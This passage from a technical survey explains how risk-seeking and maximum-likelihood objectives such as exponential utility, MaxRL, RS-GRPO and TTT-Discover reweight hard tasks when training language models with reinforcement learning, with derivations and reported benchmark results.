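The tilted distribution belongs to the variational side of the parallel, where the reference stays fixed. On the likelihood side, training improves the risk-sensitive value of the model itself. Let $p$ now be the current model's probability of a correct answer to one task. With a reward of 0 or 1,

$$\beta V_\beta = \log\big(1-p+p\,e^\beta\big).$$

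Subtracting $\beta$ gives $\log\big(p+(1-p)e^{-\beta}\big)$ and does not change the best policy. This is the log probability that an optimality variable equals 1, where the variable is always 1 after a correct answer and is 1 with probability $e^{-\beta}$ after an incorrect one. As $\beta$ grows, the variable approaches the verifier's output, and the objective approaches $\log p$, an ordinary log likelihood.

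By the chain rule, the gradient is $w_\beta(p)\,\nabla p$, with weight

$$w_\beta(p) = \frac{e^\beta-1}{1-p+p\,e^\beta} = \frac{1}{p + 1/(e^\beta-1)}.$$

The term $1/(e^\beta-1)$ vanishes as $\beta$ grows, so the weight tends to $1/p$, which is the weight under maximum likelihood. For a task with a 1% success rate, the weight is 6.0 at $\beta = 2$, 34.9 at $\beta = 4$ and 96.8 at $\beta = 8$, and the limit is 100. Maximising the expected reward gives every task a weight of 1.

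On a single task these objectives share an optimum, because they all rise with $p$. Their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, which affects training speed. If a single parameter $u$ sets the success probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, then at a small fixed learning rate, gradient ascent on the expected reward takes about 19 times as long as gradient ascent on $\log p$ to move $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5. A larger learning rate could remove this difference for one task, but no single learning rate could remove it for many tasks with different success rates.

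With several tasks, the weights also determine which improvements count for more. Suppose a model can raise its success rate either on a hard task from 1% to 2% or on an easier one from 50% to 60%. Improving the easier task increases the expected reward more (0.10 against 0.01), but improving the hard one increases the log likelihood more (0.69 against 0.18). Exponential utility increases more with the easier task at $\beta = 2$ and with the hard one at $\beta = 4$. If the model could solve every task perfectly, all the objectives would again have the same best policy.

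### MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, which approaches the log likelihood without exponential utility. It starts from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The probability that $k$ independent answers all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which is one minus pass@k. The gradient of the log likelihood is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Expected-reward training keeps only the first term. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives a task the weight

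$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

The method needs only a small change to standard code. Suppose the model samples $N$ answers and $K$ of them are correct. REINFORCE adds up $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the correct answers $y$ and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by $K$ instead, and makes no update if $K = 0$. Given that an answer is correct, the expected value of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is $\nabla\log p$. The expected MaxRL update is therefore $(1-(1-p)^N)\nabla\log p$, where $1-(1-p)^N$ is the probability of at least one correct answer. This update equals the gradient of the series with $N$ terms, so more samples bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

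In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over all samples to reduce noise. Because it still skips groups with no correct answer, the number of terms falls to $N-1$.

GRPO has an implicit weight too, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. The following table compares the weights.

| Success probability | Expected reward | Exponential, β = 2 | Exponential, β = 4 | MaxRL, 16 terms | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
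|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.0 | 34.9 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to equally extreme easy and hard tasks, for example one the model solves 99% of the time and one it fails 99% of the time. For very hard tasks, MaxRL's weight cannot exceed the number of terms, $T$, and the exponential weight cannot exceed $e^\beta-1$. The two limits are equal when $\beta = \log(T+1)$, which is 2.8 for 16 terms and 4.9 for 128.

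#### Experiments

The first test used image classification on ImageNet, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible. The reward was 1 for naming the right class. REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL improved as the number of samples grew and eventually tracked exact maximum likelihood training closely.

In the second test, a small network with 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes drawn from a set of a million. With 4 samples per maze, MaxRL outperformed RLOO, a less noisy version of REINFORCE, even when RLOO had 128. MaxRL with 16 samples also outperformed GRPO with 128.

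A third test trained a 360-million-parameter language model for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k then fell far below the original model's. MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the original model's for much of the training.

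The largest test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. When a perfect verifier selected the correct answers, MaxRL's sampling was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO's. That advantage applies to tasks such as programming or formal proof, where checking is reliable. MaxRL also requires rewards of 0 or 1.

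### Risk-sensitive GRPO

Exponential utility handles graded rewards as well. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, put it into GRPO and called the result RS-GRPO. Each answer $y_i$ in a group of $N$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac1\beta\left(\frac{e^{\beta r(y_i)}}{\frac1N\sum_{j}e^{\beta r(y_j)}}-1\right),$$

which multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$ in the update. Since Jiang and colleagues keep the factor $1/\beta$, the weight on a task is $w_\beta(p)/\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 8 increases the weight from 3.0 to 12.1 at a success rate of 1%, but lowers it from 0.76 to 0.25 at 50%.

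With graded rewards, risk-seeking can change the direction of learning even on a single task. Suppose a model gives three answers, with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, with probabilities 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. A gradient step of size 1 on expected reward, applied to the log probabilities, lowers the best answer's probability from 1% to 0.95%, because the second-best answer is common and better than average. A step of the same size on the risk-seeking objective with $\beta = 8$ raises it to 1.04%. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ always raises the best answer's probability, but that beyond some point a larger $\beta$ makes the increase smaller.

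They tested this on a problem with 100 actions, where the policy began concentrated near an action with reward 0.6 and the best action had reward 1. The policy found the best action when $\beta$ was 4 or more, and otherwise stayed at a reward of 0.6. This resembles the risk-seeking escape from the trap in Cliffworld. A risk-seeking update can amplify a rare success, but in sampled training the success must first appear in a sample.

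Five language models were then trained on mathematics problems and evaluated on six benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, for three of the models.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

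Jiang and colleagues recommend $\beta = 2$, a mild setting, as the best compromise between pass@1 and pass@k. Methods that optimise pass@k directly scored higher on pass@32 with the 7-billion-parameter model, at up to 51.0%, but lower on pass@1. RS-GRPO improved on GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct but fell below the untrained model at high values of $k$. Risk-seeking therefore reduced the loss of diversity but did not always prevent it.

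Compared with GRPO, accuracy rose from zero to as much as 40% on 8% of problems, and fell from that range to zero on 3%. It dropped below 100% on 3% of problems and rose to 100% on 1%.

### Whether maximum likelihood is the right weight

MaxRL and RS-GRPO, which come from separate groups, both improved pass@k by giving more weight to hard problems, but this does not show that $1/p$ is the best weight. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies the weights $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard problems even more. Zheng argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on the measure of success, how easily each problem's success rate changes, and noise.

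A fair comparison also has to hold the size of the update fixed, since larger weights produce larger steps. Suppose that tasks do not interfere with each other. Let $v(p)$ be the contribution of a task to the measure of success, and $\ell$ the squared length of $\nabla p$ for that task. For a short update of fixed length, the improvement is then proportional to

$$\frac{\sum v'(p)\,w(p)\,\ell}{\sqrt{\sum w(p)^2\,\ell}},$$

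where the sums run over tasks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when $w(p)$ is proportional to $v'(p)$. If the measure is pass@1, the best weight is the same for every task, so ordinary expected-reward training gives the fastest immediate improvement. Maximum likelihood can win on pass@1 only over many steps, by making progress on tasks that would otherwise teach the model nothing. MaxRL's slow start and later lead on GSM8K fit this explanation.

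Larger weights on rare correct answers also make training more sensitive to noise. If one of 16 samples is correct, REINFORCE multiplies that sample's gradient by 1/16, MaxRL by 1, and Zheng's method with $\gamma = 2$ by 8.5. A single lucky or badly reasoned answer can then have a large effect. Zheng relies on derivations and a stylised example, which show that maximum likelihood need not be the best choice but do not identify a better one in practice.

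### Combining risk-seeking with a KL penalty

A risk-seeking objective suits scientific discovery especially well, because one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on the single problem they want to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, ran for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step and cost about $500 per problem. It could start attempts from earlier solutions, which it chose using the best result each had led to rather than the average.

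The objective is $\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta R}]$, with a separate $\beta$ for each starting solution. When $\beta$ was constant, large values made early training unstable, and small values gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore choose $\beta$ by limiting the KL divergence between the current policy and the same policy reweighted by $e^{\beta R}$.

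Suppose half the attempts earn 1.0, half earn 0.9, and the limit is 0.3 nats. Then $\beta$ is about 19, and the better attempts get 87% of the weight. If the rewards later narrow to 1.00 and 0.99, $\beta$ rises to about 187 and the weights stay the same. Relative entropy policy search used a similar limit to set $\beta$, but it took the reweighted distribution as the next policy, whereas here the distribution only determines the weights in a gradient step.

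| Problem | Best human result | Previous best AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Graphics-processor program on an A100 chip, microseconds | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| The same task on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest, score | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Denoising of single-cell data, score | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

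These records reflect the whole system, including the reuse of earlier solutions, so they do not isolate the effect of the objective.

TTT-Discover also penalises departures from the original model $\rho$. Its advantage for an attempt $y$ is

$$A(y) = \frac{e^{\beta R(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\beta R}]} - 1 - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed $\beta$, this is the policy gradient of $\beta V_\beta(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$. Dividing by $\beta$ and applying the Gibbs formula to the first term gives

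$$V_\beta(\pi) - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi) - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\Big\}.$$

The distribution $q$ is weighted towards the best of $\pi$'s attempts. With $\lambda = 0$, only the risk-seeking objective remains. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, $\pi$ stays at $\rho$, and the right side becomes the ordinary KL-regularised problem with $q$ as the new policy. In statistical terms, the combined objective is maximum likelihood with a penalty that keeps the fitted model near a prior guess.

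The combined objective also divides changes differently among tasks. Suppose the original model solves a hard task 1% of the time and an easier one 50% of the time, rewards are 0 or 1, and the KL penalty has weight 1. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty solves the hard task 2.7% of the time and the easier one 73% of the time. Replacing the expected reward with $\beta V_\beta$ at $\beta = 4$ raises these rates to 26% and 78%. Keeping expected reward and lowering the penalty weight to 0.28 would also give 26% on the hard task, but it would raise the rate on the easier task to 97% and move the policy much further from the original model.

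A risk-seeking objective with a KL penalty does not guarantee diverse solutions. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, reran TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and 64 attempts per round. They grouped correct solutions by type of algorithm and measured the entropy of the distribution over types. By round 5, the entropy had fallen to an average of 0.65 bits, below the 1 bit that an even split between two types would give.

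Their own method trains five variants of the model and rewards attempts on which the variants disagree, a sign that the model has something left to learn. It kept the entropy at about 1.42 bits, and its best solution was better on three of the four problems. The runs were much smaller than those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, so they do not test the original records, but they show that a training objective can favour exceptional solutions and still narrow the search for them.
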